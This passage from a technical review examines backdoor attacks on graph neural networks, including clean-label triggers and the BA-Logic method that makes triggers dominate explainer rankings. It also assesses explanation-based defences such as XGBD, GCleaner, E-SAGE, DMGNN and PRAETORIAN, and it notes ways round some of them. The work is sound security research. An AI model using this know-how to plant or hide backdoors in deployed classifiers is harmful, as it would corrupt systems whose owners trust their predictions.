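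When poisoned nodes keep their correct labels, training does little to teach the network the trigger. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a training example pushes up the score of its label in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that label. If the attacker attaches a trigger to a node of the target class that the network already classifies correctly with a probability of 0.95, the push is 0.05, and only part of it goes towards learning the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned node comes from another class, and the network may give the target class a probability of only 0.05. The push is then 0.95, which is 19 times as strong.

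Dirty-label examples also train the network to predict the target class despite contrary evidence, since each one combines the trigger with genuine signs of another class. Clean-label examples contain no such conflict. They therefore don't train the network for the test-time attack, in which the attacker attaches the trigger to a node from another class, whose neighbours are all evidence against the target class.

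Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, give a similar account for whole graphs. Graphs of the target class contain many ordinary patterns that already identify the class, and these overshadow the trigger during training. Zhang, Ma and Dai reach the same conclusion for single nodes and try to measure the effect with an explainer.

### Trigger importance and the bound on success

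For each poisoned node, an explainer ranks the surrounding nodes by their importance to the prediction. Zhang, Ma and Dai then calculate how often trigger nodes appear near the top of the ranking, which they call the important rate of trigger ($\gamma$). For existing attacks on the Cora citation network, $\gamma$ ranged from 12% to 42% within the top three places, so most of the nodes ranked as most important were genuine.

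A theorem connects this rate to the attack's chance of success. Take a node $v_i$ of class $y_i$ with $\deg_i$ neighbours, and let $y_t$ be the target class. Each node has $d$ features of size at most $S$, and $\mu_y$ is the average feature vector of class $y$. For $\gamma<\tfrac12$, the probability that the network $f$ assigns the triggered node to the target class satisfies

$$P\bigl(f(v_i)=y_t\bigr)\le 2d\,\exp\left(-\frac{\deg_i\,\bigl(\tfrac12-\gamma\bigr)^2\,\lVert\mu_{y_t}-\mu_{y_i}\rVert^2}{2dS^2}\right)$$

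The network averages the features of a node's neighbours. If a share $\gamma$ of them look like the target class and the rest look like the node's own class, the expected average lies a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from the node's own class centre to the target's. The label changes only beyond the halfway point, so random variation in the features has to carry the average across the remaining $\tfrac12-\gamma$ of the distance. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded quantities strays that far from its expected value.

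For the two ends of the range on Cora, the squared term is

$$(0.5-0.12)^2=0.1444,\qquad(0.5-0.42)^2=0.0064$$

so the exponent is about 23 times larger for the least important trigger than for the most important one. Suppose that the other factors in the exponent multiply to 100 and that there are 1,433 features, as on Cora. At 12%, the bound limits the attacker's chance of success to about 0.15%. At 42%, it comes to about 1,500, which is no limit at all, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

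On Cora, the bound is uninformative at both values. A paper in this dataset has about four neighbours, and each word feature is either 0 or 1, so the other factors in the exponent cannot multiply to more than about 2. Even at 12%, the right-hand side is over 2,000. The theorem explains the direction of the effect, but it does not predict the failures the researchers observed.

The proof in the appendix also has $1-\gamma$ where the formula above has $\tfrac12-\gamma$, because it measures the distance to the centre of the target class. A node needs to get only halfway there to change its label, so $1-\gamma$ makes the bound stricter than the argument justifies. A larger gap is that the proof defines $\gamma$ as the share of a node's neighbours that belong to the trigger, instead of using the explainer's ranking. Three trigger nodes beside four genuine neighbours give $\gamma=3/7$ (about 0.43),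 regardless of what the trigger looks like or how much the network has learned to rely on it.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it can explain why an unimportant trigger fails but cannot show that an important one succeeds. It provides no information once $\gamma$ exceeds one half. The case for making triggers important therefore depends on experiments.

### Training a trigger to outscore its neighbours

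BA-Logic makes the trigger's importance a training objective. The attacker alternates between training a surrogate model on the poisoned graph, with all labels correct, and training a generator that designs a trigger for each poisoned node, which is a small group of new nodes attached to it. After the surrogate has learned from the current triggers, the generator adjusts them so that the surrogate assigns triggered nodes to the target class, and so that the trigger nodes together are more important to that prediction than all the node's genuine neighbours together. The trigger nodes must also stay similar to the nodes they are attached to.

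The importance scores come from gradient sensitivity, which needs the least computation of the four explainers described earlier and lets the attacker compute directly how the trigger should change. GNNExplainer would have to run a new search for every score, which is slow and makes that change hard to work out. The generator is trained only to make the trigger's scores exceed those of the genuine neighbours by a fixed margin, because rewarding ever larger gradients would damage the network's ordinary performance.

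The 2021 attack ranks nodes once, on a clean network. BA-Logic recalculates their importance throughout training on a poisoned surrogate, so its scores come from a network much like the one the victim will end up with.

BA-Logic also chooses which nodes to poison, picking members of the target class that a clean network does not confidently recognise. In the earlier arithmetic, a node whose correct label has a probability of 0.3 gives a push of 0.7 instead of 0.05, so learning the trigger reduces the training loss more.

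Zhang, Ma and Dai ran GNNExplainer on the poisoned nodes to check whether the triggers had become important. BA-Logic's triggers scored close to the maximum, while those of two strong competitors mostly scored in the lower part of the range. GNNExplainer was not used to design the triggers, so the attack had not merely exploited a quirk of the gradient method. The check is also more informative on poisoned training nodes than on test nodes, because a trigger that changes a test node's label is important almost by definition, while a poisoned node of the target class could keep its label without the trigger.

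### Results with correct labels

Zhang, Ma and Dai tested the attack on Cora and three larger graphs: Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers; Flickr, a network of 89,250 images; and Arxiv, with 169,343 papers. They adapted earlier attacks to poison only nodes already in the target class. UGBA makes its triggers resemble the nodes they are attached to, DPGBA trains them to look like ordinary data, and GTA is Xi and colleagues' attack with tailored triggers. Each figure below is the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over three kinds of victim graph neural network.

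| Graph | Adapted 2021 attack | GTA | DPGBA | UGBA | BA-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 29.3 | 34.6 | 59.5 | 68.3 | 98.2 |
| Pubmed | 31.0 | 41.1 | 65.8 | 68.7 | 96.9 |
| Flickr | 32.2 | 48.0 | 69.4 | 68.1 | 99.9 |
| Arxiv | 28.0 | 36.0 | 59.5 | 70.8 | 98.0 |

Across the twelve combinations of graph and network, BA-Logic succeeded between 94.9% and 100% of the time, and clean accuracy never dropped by more than 1.4 points. The adapted 2021 attack succeeded between 27% and 32% of the time and lowered clean accuracy on Cora by about ten points. Xu and Picek's clean-label attack, which uses random triggers, never exceeded 23% and almost never worked on Flickr or Arxiv.

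These figures are limited evidence about the 2021 attack. The adapted version uses GNNExplainer to choose which nodes to poison and attaches a random subgraph to them, so it tests neither the original feature trigger nor least-important placement. The comparisons with UGBA and DPGBA are more convincing, partly because Dai helped to design both and knew how to run them properly.

The attacker in these tests never saw the victim's network and used a graph convolutional network (GCN) as the surrogate. A GCN is a standard design that takes a weighted average over a node's neighbours. The triggers worked about as well on GAT and GIN, which combine neighbours differently, so importance learned on one network can carry over to another. Xu and colleagues had not tested this. Networks that sample only some of each node's neighbours during training were slightly harder to attack. On a graph of 2.4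 million products, the success rate was 87% with a GCN surrogate and 84% with GraphSAGE.

BA-Logic also needs few poisoned nodes. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 18% for DPGBA, 15% for UGBA and 5% for the adapted 2021 attack. With 50, it reached 96%. In the main experiment on Arxiv, 200 poisoned nodes, about one in 850, were enough.

#### How much comes from importance

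Zhang, Ma and Dai tested the parts of BA-Logic by removing them one at a time. Without the importance objective, the success rate on Pubmed and Arxiv fell by what they call a large margin. Poisoning randomly chosen nodes also lowered the success rate and made it vary more between runs. Requiring too much importance was also harmful, because it made the generator's other objectives harder to meet.

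They also ran the competing attacks with BA-Logic's method of choosing nodes. ECGBA, a clean-label attack with a single-node trigger, gained between 18 and 29 points, reaching 62% on Flickr. DPGBA gained between 2 and 10. UGBA gained less than a point on Cora and Pubmed, and its average on Flickr and Arxiv did not change. No competitor exceeded 72%, so most of BA-Logic's advantage comes from the design of its triggers. This agrees with the ablation, although the importance objective is not the only difference between BA-Logic's triggers and the others.

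#### Whole graphs

The results for whole graphs are less reliable. BA-Logic had success rates of 92.2% on MUTAG (a small set of molecules), 96.2% on NCI1 (a set of chemical compounds) and 89.7% on PROTEINS. In the same table, two competing attacks have success rates of 61.35% and 68.06% on NCI1, and 67.14% and 57.67% on PROTEINS. The same four numbers appear in the same order for two other attacks on a different task, predicting missing edges. The obvious explanation is a copying error. The clean accuracy on NCI1 of the network that BA-Logic attacked is 62% in this table and 80% in another.

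The second table compares BA-Logic with two clean-label attacks that Zhang, Ma and Dai adapted from video recognition. They used GNNExplainer to put the triggers on the least important nodes. Both attacks also alter the original features to weaken the genuine evidence for the label. The better of the two scored below BA-Logic on MUTAG (90.2% against 92.2%) and PROTEINS (86.4% against 89.7%), but slightly above it on NCI1 (95.2% against 94.4%). The difference on MUTAG amounts to about one graph, because the dataset has only 188 graphs and the researchers attacked at most a quarter of them.

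If these figures are right, a clean-label attack can succeed from an unimportant position as long as the attacker also weakens the evidence elsewhere in the graph. The trigger has to be strong relative to the genuine evidence, so an attacker can either strengthen the trigger or weaken that evidence. BA-Logic's method has a practical advantage because the attacker only adds nodes and never edits existing ones.

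### Defences tested against BA-Logic

Zhang, Ma and Dai tested BA-Logic against four existing defences on each of the four graphs. GCN-Prune cuts edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and GNNGuard gives such edges less weight. RobustGCN represents each node by a range of values so that it can discount noisy nodes. RIGBD looks for nodes whose predictions change when it drops edges at random. BA-Logic's success rate stayed above 95% against the first three and above 93% against RIGBD.

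The similarity requirement explains why GCN-Prune and GNNGuard have trouble with BA-Logic, since they look for nodes that don't resemble their neighbours. Zhang, Ma and Dai's explanation for RIGBD is less satisfactory. They argue that a poisoned node keeps its correct label when RIGBD removes the trigger, so nothing unusual happens. But every attack in the comparison left the labels correct, and RIGBD reduced the success rate of every attack except BA-Logic to below 0.4%. BA-Logic also deliberately poisons nodes that are hard for a clean network to classify, and their labels should be the most likely to change when the trigger is removed, so something else about its triggers must account for the difference.

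The researchers then designed four defences against BA-Logic in particular, each meant to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few nodes.

- Explainability regularisation measures how much each neighbour contributes to a prediction, and penalises the network during training when a few neighbours dominate.
- Gradient masking trains a network once, uses gradients to find predictions that depend heavily on a single neighbour, cuts the edges involved and trains again.
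- Collaborative defence combines the predictions of several networks trained independently on different splits of the data.
- Sampling and masking repeatedly hides important edges during training and penalises predictions that change as a result.

Each cell below gives BA-Logic's attack success rate, then the drop in clean accuracy compared with the same defence on unpoisoned data, both in per cent.

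| Defence | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability regularisation | 89.1 / 12.3 | 89.5 / 19.3 | 79.4 / 4.9 | 80.1 / 4.7 |
| Gradient masking | 95.3 / 11.8 | 88.1 / 20.0 | 84.8 / 6.3 | 92.4 / 5.6 |
| Collaborative defence | 90.5 / 14.1 | 83.3 / 17.5 | 92.3 / 5.6 | 85.4 / 4.1 |
| Sampling and masking | 79.6 / 8.4 | 86.4 / 20.1 | 85.9 / 6.8 | 81.1 / 5.8 |

On Flickr and Arxiv, explainability regularisation was the most effective of the four defences, but about four in five attacks still succeeded. No defence brought the success rate below 79%.

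One possible reason is the way these defences measure dominance. Explainability regularisation and gradient masking look for low entropy, which means that a prediction depends on very few neighbours. Suppose a node has four equally important neighbours, which gives an entropy of $\ln 4\approx1.39$. The attacker then attaches three trigger nodes that take 30% of the importance each and leave the original four with 2.5% each. The entropy is now

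$$-3\,(0.3\ln0.3)-4\,(0.025\ln0.025)\approx1.45$$

so by this measure the prediction has become less concentrated, although the trigger accounts for 90% of it. A single dominant neighbour would be easy to spot, but three that share the influence may not be. Zhang, Ma and Dai did not test this explanation.

The accuracy losses could help a defender detect tampering. These defences barely reduce accuracy on unpoisoned data, but they reduce it by 4 to 20 points on data poisoned by BA-Logic. The researchers interpret this as a sign of how hard the backdoor is to remove. But an owner could train on the same data with and without explainability regularisation and compare the results. On clean Cora data, accuracy would be about 84% both times. On data poisoned by BA-Logic, it would be about 84% without the defence and 72% with it. A gap that large would be a warning, but it would not identify the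 poisoned nodes. Some attacks that barely work would also produce it, so it would be better evidence of tampering than of a working backdoor.

None of the eight defences checks each training example's explanation and flags suspicious ones, as Downer and colleagues' detector does for whole graphs. Gradient masking comes closest, because it uses importance scores to choose which edges to cut. Zhang, Ma and Dai consider detection a weaker goal than removing a backdoor's effect, and note that successful detection would lead to removal. A detector might still succeed where these defences failed. BA-Logic's triggers score close to GNNExplainer's maximum, which gives a defender who runs the same explainer on the trained network an unusually strong signal to look for.

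## The case that explanations help defenders find and remove triggers

A trigger has to change the prediction for graphs that still contain most of the evidence for their true class, so the backdoored network must give a few trigger nodes more weight than all of that evidence. In a clean graph, the evidence is usually spread over many nodes and edges. An explainer limited to a few edges should therefore capture nearly everything that matters to the prediction in a triggered graph, but only part of it in a clean one.

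In *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, Jiang and Li (2022) used this idea to build what they describe as the first backdoor defence for graph neural networks. They compare a clean graph to a picture of a cat, which is still recognisable when its ears are covered. A triggered graph has no other features that support its prediction, so the prediction fails once the trigger is removed. Later defences used the same idea to search training data for poisoned graphs, cut triggers out of large networks of nodes, and repair models that already contained a backdoor.

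### The explainability score

Jiang and Li's defence checks each graph that arrives at a trained network. It scores the edges with integrated gradients, a method that avoids the main weakness of gradient sensitivity. The score of edge $i$ is

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output, $x_i$ is 1 because the edge is present, and the baseline $x_i'$ is normally 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the whole path from the baseline to the graph. The scores add up to the total change in output along that path, so they cannot all vanish when the network is certain, as those of gradient sensitivity do.

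The highest-scoring edges form the explanatory subgraph $G^S$. Jiang and Li then calculate the two fidelities for this one graph and subtract one from the other. The probability $f(G)$ for the whole graph cancels out:

$$\text{ES}=\bigl(f(G)-f(G\setminus G^S)\bigr)-\bigl(f(G)-f(G^S)\bigr)=f(G^S)-f(G\setminus G^S)$$

The explainability score (ES) is the probability of the predicted class on the explanatory subgraph alone, minus its probability on the rest of the graph. It is close to 1 if the subgraph is enough to produce the prediction and the rest is not. The defender calculates the score for each graph in a small set known to be clean and uses the highest score as the threshold. If a new graph scores at or above the threshold, the defender deletes the edges of its explanatory subgraph and classifies what is left.

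Suppose that poisoning has trained a larger version of the toy network to subtract 6 from the $4\times1.2-2$ in the exponent whenever the toy molecule's three carbons form a ring, and that the target class is "harmless". The attacker closes the ring by adding a C1–C3 bond. The table compares the original molecule with the triggered one, assuming the explainer picks the right bonds each time.

| | Clean molecule | Triggered molecule |
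|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | mutagenic | harmless |
| Explanatory subgraph | two N–O bonds | three C–C bonds |
| Probability on the whole graph | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Probability on the subgraph alone | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Probability without the subgraph | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Explainability score | 0.76 | 0.94 |

If the clean molecule has the highest score in the validation set, the threshold is 0.76 and the defender catches the triggered molecule. Deleting the three carbon bonds returns the probability of "mutagenic", the correct label, to 0.94. Two of those bonds belonged to the original molecule, but this network doesn't use them.

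The clean molecule also scores high because a nitro group, like a trigger, is small and decisive. A clean molecule with two nitro groups would score 0.88, leaving a gap of only 0.06. The premise that clean evidence is diffuse therefore depends on the dataset, and it is weakest where a small subgraph is enough to identify a class.

Using the highest clean score as the threshold also causes some false alarms. If the defender has $m$ clean graphs from the same source as the graphs that arrive later, a new clean graph will score above all of them with a probability of about $1/(m+1)$, or 2% for 50 graphs. Collecting more clean graphs reduces false alarms, but it can also raise the threshold and let more triggers through.

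The defender must also decide how many edges to delete without knowing how large the trigger is. Jiang and Li reason that a small trigger concentrates importance on a few edges, while a trigger of 80 edges in a graph of 100 spreads it over many. They measure this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the edge scores divided by their mean, and use it to set the share of edges to keep. The rule correctly keeps more edges when the trigger is smaller, but its scale is wrong. If a share $q$ of the edges are equally important and the others have no importance, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. For a trigger that makes up a fifth of the edges, this is 2, but the correct share to keep is 0.8. Jiang and Li say they restrict the coefficient to between 0 and 1 but do not say how. Capping it at 1 would delete no edges in this case.

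The defence was tested on the MUTAG and AIDS molecules and on Bitcoin transactions, with triggers of various sizes and densities. On MUTAG, with a trigger a fifth the size of an average graph and 5% of the training graphs poisoned, the attack success rate fell from 77% to 5%. In some other settings it fell to zero. The defence lowered clean accuracy on AIDS by four points. Most of the triggered graphs that escaped detection were sparse, which fits the method's logic, because deleting any edge from a graph with few edges does damage.

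One side experiment casts doubt on the assumption that networks learn a trigger before they learn the real task, which a popular defence for image classifiers depends on. A network with 4,611 parameters reached its best clean accuracy while the attack success rate was still low, so an owner who stopped training then would have avoided the backdoor almost entirely. A network with 27,973 parameters learned the trigger and the real task at about the same time.

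### Searching the training data

Image classifiers tend to fit poisoned examples within the first few passes through the data, so a defender can look for the examples with the lowest early loss. Guan, Du and Liu (2023), in *XGBD*, tried this on graphs. They poisoned 10% of the training graphs, trained a GIN network for one pass and selected the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss. Of the selected graphs, 28.57% were poisoned on AIDS and 38.23% on ENZYMES, a set of 600 protein structures. Low loss therefore found more poisoned graphs than the 10% expected from random selection, but most of the selected graphs were clean. Guan and colleagues suggest that a subgraph is harder for a network to learn than a patch of pixels.

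Their own method, XGBD, measures the loss on the explanatory subgraph instead of on the whole graph. It has four steps.

1. The defender trains a helper model on the suspect data with a modified "trap" loss.
2. An explainer, SubgraphX by default, extracts a small explanatory subgraph from every training graph.
3. The defender adds the subgraph's immediate neighbours, in case the explainer missed part of a trigger.
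4. The helper model classifies each expanded subgraph. If its loss for the graph's given label is below a threshold $\tau$, the defender flags the graph.

The experiments used a threshold of $10^{-5}$, so the fragment alone must give the label a probability of at least 99.999%. In the distribution that Guan and colleagues plot, every poisoned fragment had a loss below 0.005, and more than 99% of clean fragments had a loss above that value.

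The trap loss is meant to keep the helper model from fitting clean graphs too well. With $\ell$ as the ordinary loss on one graph and $\gamma=0.5$, it is

$$L_{\text{trap}}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\ell-\gamma)^2\bigr]$$

Most graphs settle near a loss of 0.5, where the model gives the right label a probability of about 61%. Guan and colleagues argue that poisoned graphs are easy enough to learn that they reach a much lower loss. But the objective penalises a loss of 0 as much as a loss of 1 (0.25 in both cases), so it pushes poisoned graphs back towards 0.5 as well.

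The experiments used three attacks: random subgraphs, GTA, and a version of Xu and colleagues' attack. The table gives XGBD's accuracy and the area under the curve (AUC) for three detectors. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned graph as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The low-loss detector is ABL, which comes from image classification. The last column gives the results of Guan and colleagues' retest of the explainability score.

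| Dataset and attack | XGBD accuracy | XGBD AUC | Low-loss AUC | Explainability score AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, random | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| MUTAG, most-important | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MUTAG, GTA | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| AIDS, random | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| AIDS, most-important | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| AIDS, GTA | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| ENZYMES, random | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
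| ENZYMES, most-important | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| ENZYMES, GTA | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The accuracy figures are flattering because only a tenth of the graphs were poisoned, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.90. One that caught three poisoned graphs in ten with no false alarms would reach 0.93. On AUC, XGBD averages 0.87 against 0.81 for the low-loss method. It is clearly ahead on ENZYMES under random placement and GTA, but behind on AIDS against two of the three attacks.

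An ablation gives better evidence for explanations, because nearly all of the improvement in AUC came from examining the explanatory subgraph. Ranking graphs by their training loss gave an AUC of 0.81, and adding the explainer raised it to 0.92. Expanding the subgraph raised it to 0.93, and adding the trap loss raised it to 0.94, which matches the MUTAG result for random triggers. These last two gains are both well within the variation between runs, so the trap loss mattered little.

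Two choices in the set-up may have made the method look more effective than it is. First, Guan and colleagues limited the explanatory subgraph to a size of four on MUTAG and AIDS and six on ENZYMES. The triggers were a fifth the size of an average graph, or 3.6, 3.1 and 6.5 nodes respectively, so the limits nearly matched the trigger sizes, which a real defender would not know. The results did hold up on MUTAG when they varied the trigger from 15% to 40% of the graph's size. Second, they implemented Xu and colleagues' attack by putting the trigger on the *most* important nodes, so the table includes no test of the placement that Xu and colleagues recommended for hiding a trigger.

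The retest of Jiang and Li's score is not quite fair either. Guan and colleagues calculated the score with GNNExplainer, which did worse than random on one earlier test of whole-graph explanations, while Jiang and Li had used integrated gradients. The retest's AUC of 0.54 to 0.66 is only slightly better than chance and far below what Jiang and Li's own results suggest, but it may reflect the explainer more than the score. Downer and colleagues later looked for a more dependable signal by combining seven measures.

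XGBD was less sensitive to the choice of explainer. Its AUC was usually a few points lower with GNNExplainer than with SubgraphX. PGExplainer, which trains one small network to produce the edge masks for every graph, gave an AUC close to that of SubgraphX. It took about a second per graph, compared with about six seconds for GNNExplainer and between 23 and 88 for SubgraphX. At 23 seconds per graph, SubgraphX would take about 13 hours to process the 2,000 graphs in the AIDS dataset one at a time, although a defender can process many graphs at once.

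### Repairing a model

Finding poisoned graphs doesn't help someone who has downloaded a trained network and has no access to its training data. It may not be enough even for someone who has the data, because a few missed examples can plant a backdoor. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents GCleaner, a method that works directly on the trained network. It reconstructs something that acts like the trigger, then trains the network to ignore it.

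The reconstruction depends on a side effect of backdoors, which is that a backdoored network represents two unrelated graphs almost identically if both contain the trigger. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between such representations, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For the 2021 explainer-based attack, the similarity rose from 0.43 without the trigger to 0.91 with it. In a clean network, adding a trigger raised it only from 0.37 to 0.42.

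GCleaner therefore trains a small generator to produce a subgraph that makes all clean graphs look alike to the network. It places this subgraph on the nodes that GNNExplainer ranks *least* important in each graph, the same position that Xu and colleagues recommended to attackers. On important nodes, the subgraph could change the prediction merely by destroying the evidence for the true class. If it changes the prediction while that evidence is intact, the network must be giving it exceptional weight.

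The next stage, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call unlearning, uses two copies of the network. They fine-tune one copy on clean data and freeze it as a teacher. The other copy is the student, the network under repair. For a clean graph $G$ and the same graph $G'$ with the reconstructed trigger in it, the student minimises

$$\lVert F(G')-F(G)\rVert^2+\lVert F(G)-F_{\text{teacher}}(G)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_l\lVert H_l(G')-H_l(G)\rVert$$

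where $F$ gives the network's raw class scores. The first term makes the student give the same answer with and without the trigger. The second preserves its performance on clean graphs. In the third, $H_l$ is a heat map of the nodes that influence the prediction at layer $l$, calculated with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based explainer from computer vision. This term is small when the trigger no longer changes which nodes the network relies on.

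The GCleaner experiments used four datasets: Bitcoin transactions, scientific collaborations (COLLAB), AIDS compounds and graphs derived from fingerprints. The four attacks were random subgraphs, GTA, the 2021 explainer-based attack and *Motif-Backdoor*. The defender had clean graphs equal to 3% of the dataset. The figures below are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the four attacks. Pruning cuts edges between dissimilar nodes, and smoothing classifies random samples of each graph.

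| Dataset | No defence | ABL | Pruning | Smoothing | GCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 85.2 | 21.1 | 31.2 | 29.3 | 1.1 |
| COLLAB | 80.4 | 26.5 | 36.0 | 36.3 | 3.2 |
| AIDS | 96.9 | 39.1 | 86.6 | 64.9 | 4.9 |
| Fingerprint | 97.8 | 14.5 | 37.7 | 69.1 | 5.5 |

After GCleaner repaired a network, the attack success rate was at most 7%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 points and at most 2.7. The success rate stayed below 10% even when the clean data equalled only 1% of the dataset, or 20 graphs for AIDS. The clean graphs can also come from a different source. Repairing the AIDS network with scientific collaboration graphs left a success rate of 9% to 13%, though accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%.

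A separate comparison on the AIDS dataset supports the argument that detection alone is not enough. The researchers filtered the training data with each detector and retrained the network on what was left. Filtering with Jiang and Li's score left attack success rates of 17% to 52%, and filtering with XGBD left 9% to 32%. GTA was the hardest attack for both. GCleaner left 2% to 7%. If 5% of 1,600 training graphs are poisoned, a detector that finds four-fifths of those 80 still leaves 16, or 1% of the data.

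#### What the explainer contributes

When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues put the reconstructed trigger in random positions instead of unimportant ones, 15% to 31% of attacks still succeeded against the repaired AIDS network. When GNNExplainer chose the positions, 2% to 7% succeeded, and PGExplainer and SubgraphX gave similar results. Explanations clearly helped, but the reason is uncertain. On average, the triggers from random placement were slightly closer to the originals in the network's representation (0.71) than those from GNNExplainer were (0.64). This does not support the researchers' suggestion that random placement yields a trigger that makes the network misclassify without resembling the real one.

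The heat maps made a smaller difference. Against random-subgraph triggers on AIDS, unlearning without heat maps reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 13%. Adding them reduced it to 7% and raised accuracy from 92% to 95%. Replacing Grad-CAM with GNNExplainer during unlearning raised the success rate to 17%, which was worse than using no explainer. GNNExplainer was therefore useful for choosing positions but harmful for guiding unlearning, at least against this attack and GTA.

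GCleaner's user also has to guess the trigger's size. A single-node reconstruction left an attack success rate of 23% in one AIDS experiment, while the largest reconstruction tested cut clean accuracy to 81%. An attacker who knows about the defence could train the network to represent triggered graphs differently from one another. In the researchers' tests, attackers who did this could not get both a high success rate and good clean accuracy, because triggered graphs have to resemble the target class for the attack to work.

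### Cutting triggers out of a single large graph

None of the methods so far applies directly to node classification, where the trigger is a handful of nodes attached to somebody's account or paper. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, check each node when the network is about to classify it. They score the surrounding edges with integrated gradients, cut the top edge if its score exceeds a threshold, and repeat. The threshold depends on the node's number of edges, $\deg$:

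$$\beta=0.45+\frac{0.35}{1+e^{1.2(\deg-3.5)}}$$

For a node with one edge this is 0.78, and for a node with ten it is almost exactly 0.45. A node with few edges depends heavily on each of its genuine neighbours, so the defender needs stronger evidence before removing one.

Repeating the cuts is important because one malicious edge can make others look unimportant until the defender cuts it. Yuan, Xu and colleagues saw this when they also tested E-SAGE against TDGIA, an attack that attaches several malicious subgraphs at prediction time and needs no backdoor. They infer that several triggers on one node could hide one another in the same way. But E-SAGE stops when it has cut about a quarter of a node's edges, so an attacker might get around it by adding more malicious edges than it will cut. A node with four genuine edges and three malicious ones would lose at most two, so at least one malicious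 edge would survive.

Pruning by similarity hardly affected UGBA, but E-SAGE reduced its success rate from 80% to 6% on Cora, from 93% to 6% on Pubmed and from 98% to 0.1% on Flickr. The formula for these rates does not exclude nodes that already belong to the target class, so some of the remaining successes may be correct predictions. On clean networks, E-SAGE did not reduce accuracy for Pubmed or Flickr, but it lowered accuracy on Cora from 82.9% to 77.7%. It was also slow, taking 0.7 seconds on Flickr and 2.4 seconds on Arxiv even after the researchers reduced the number of neighbours it examines.

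#### Counterfactual explanations

*DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) looks for triggers using counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to a graph that would produce a different label. For a triggered node, that change should be removing the trigger, even if the trigger's features look ordinary.

DMGNN generates these explanations by diffusion. It adds and deletes edges at random until the graph is noisy, and trains a second network to turn the noisy version $G_n$ back into a plausible graph $\bar G_0$. Two losses, combined as $\lambda\mathcal{L}_c+\mathcal{L}_d$, guide this training. The distribution loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ keeps the result close to the original graph. The counterfactual loss penalises the result if the classifier $f$ still gives it the original label $\hat Y_{G_0}$:

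$$\mathcal{L}_c=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\bigl(1-f(\bar G_0)[\hat Y_{G_0}]\bigr)$$

If the classifier still gives the original label a probability of 0.95, this loss is about 3.0. At 0.05 it is only 0.05.

The defender does not know the target class, so DMGNN tries every class in turn. When it adds the explanation for the true target class to nodes from other classes, their labels should consistently flip to the target class. Ordinary features of a class should not have this effect, because nodes from other classes have strong features of their own.

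Each node can have many counterfactual explanations, and deleting all of them would destroy much of the graph. DMGNN narrows them down by reverse sampling. It starts from random graphs and denoises them repeatedly, keeping those that the classifier assigns to the target class with at least 90% confidence. It then prunes the one whose removal makes the classifier most confident in some other class. Sui and colleagues do not fully explain how they match a generated graph to the edges around a given node.

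In tests on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and Arxiv, with 3% of the training data poisoned, the method reduced the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA from 86–96% to 0.5–2.5%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average, with the largest drop, 3.4 points, on Pubmed. DPGBA, whose triggers look like ordinary data, was only slightly harder to remove than GTA.

Both parts of the method were necessary. Without the counterfactual loss, the DPGBA attack still succeeded 72% of the time on Arxiv. Without reverse sampling, the attack success rate stayed low, but accuracy on Pubmed fell by more than 20 points. The counterfactual explanations evidently contained a good deal of the genuine graph as well as the trigger.

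### From explanation to influence

The defences above date from 2022 to 2024. Newer repair methods include *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025), which also assumes that the defender has little clean data. The most informative recent work for this question is *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a node-classification defence called PRAETORIAN. Half of PRAETORIAN is effectively an explainer, though it does not use a named one. For every node in the training graph, it blanks out the node's features and measures how much the predictions for the neighbours change. Yang, Tang and colleagues call this external influence.

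The other half measures internal correlation, which is how easily an autoencoder can reconstruct a node's features from those of the surrounding nodes. Trigger nodes tend to follow a learned pattern, so their features predict one another well. PRAETORIAN combines both scores, propagates the combined score from trigger nodes to the nodes they attach to, and finds the largest gap in the ranking. It treats the nodes above the gap as suspects if at least five of them share a label.

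The table shows the attack success rate on Arxiv, in per cent, when the defence uses one signal or both.

| Attack | Influence only | Correlation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 48.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GTA | 0.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
| UGBA | 99.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DPGBA | 92.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Influence alone identified no trigger nodes in three of the four attacks, which is a serious problem for the premise that a trigger stands out by its importance. The cause is probably redundancy. The triggers had three nodes, and if any two can sustain the prediction, blanking out one changes almost nothing. Yuan, Xu and colleagues met the same problem with edges and solved it by cutting them one after another. SubgraphX is less affected because it removes a candidate subgraph as a unit. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against scoring nodes individually than against explanations in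 general.

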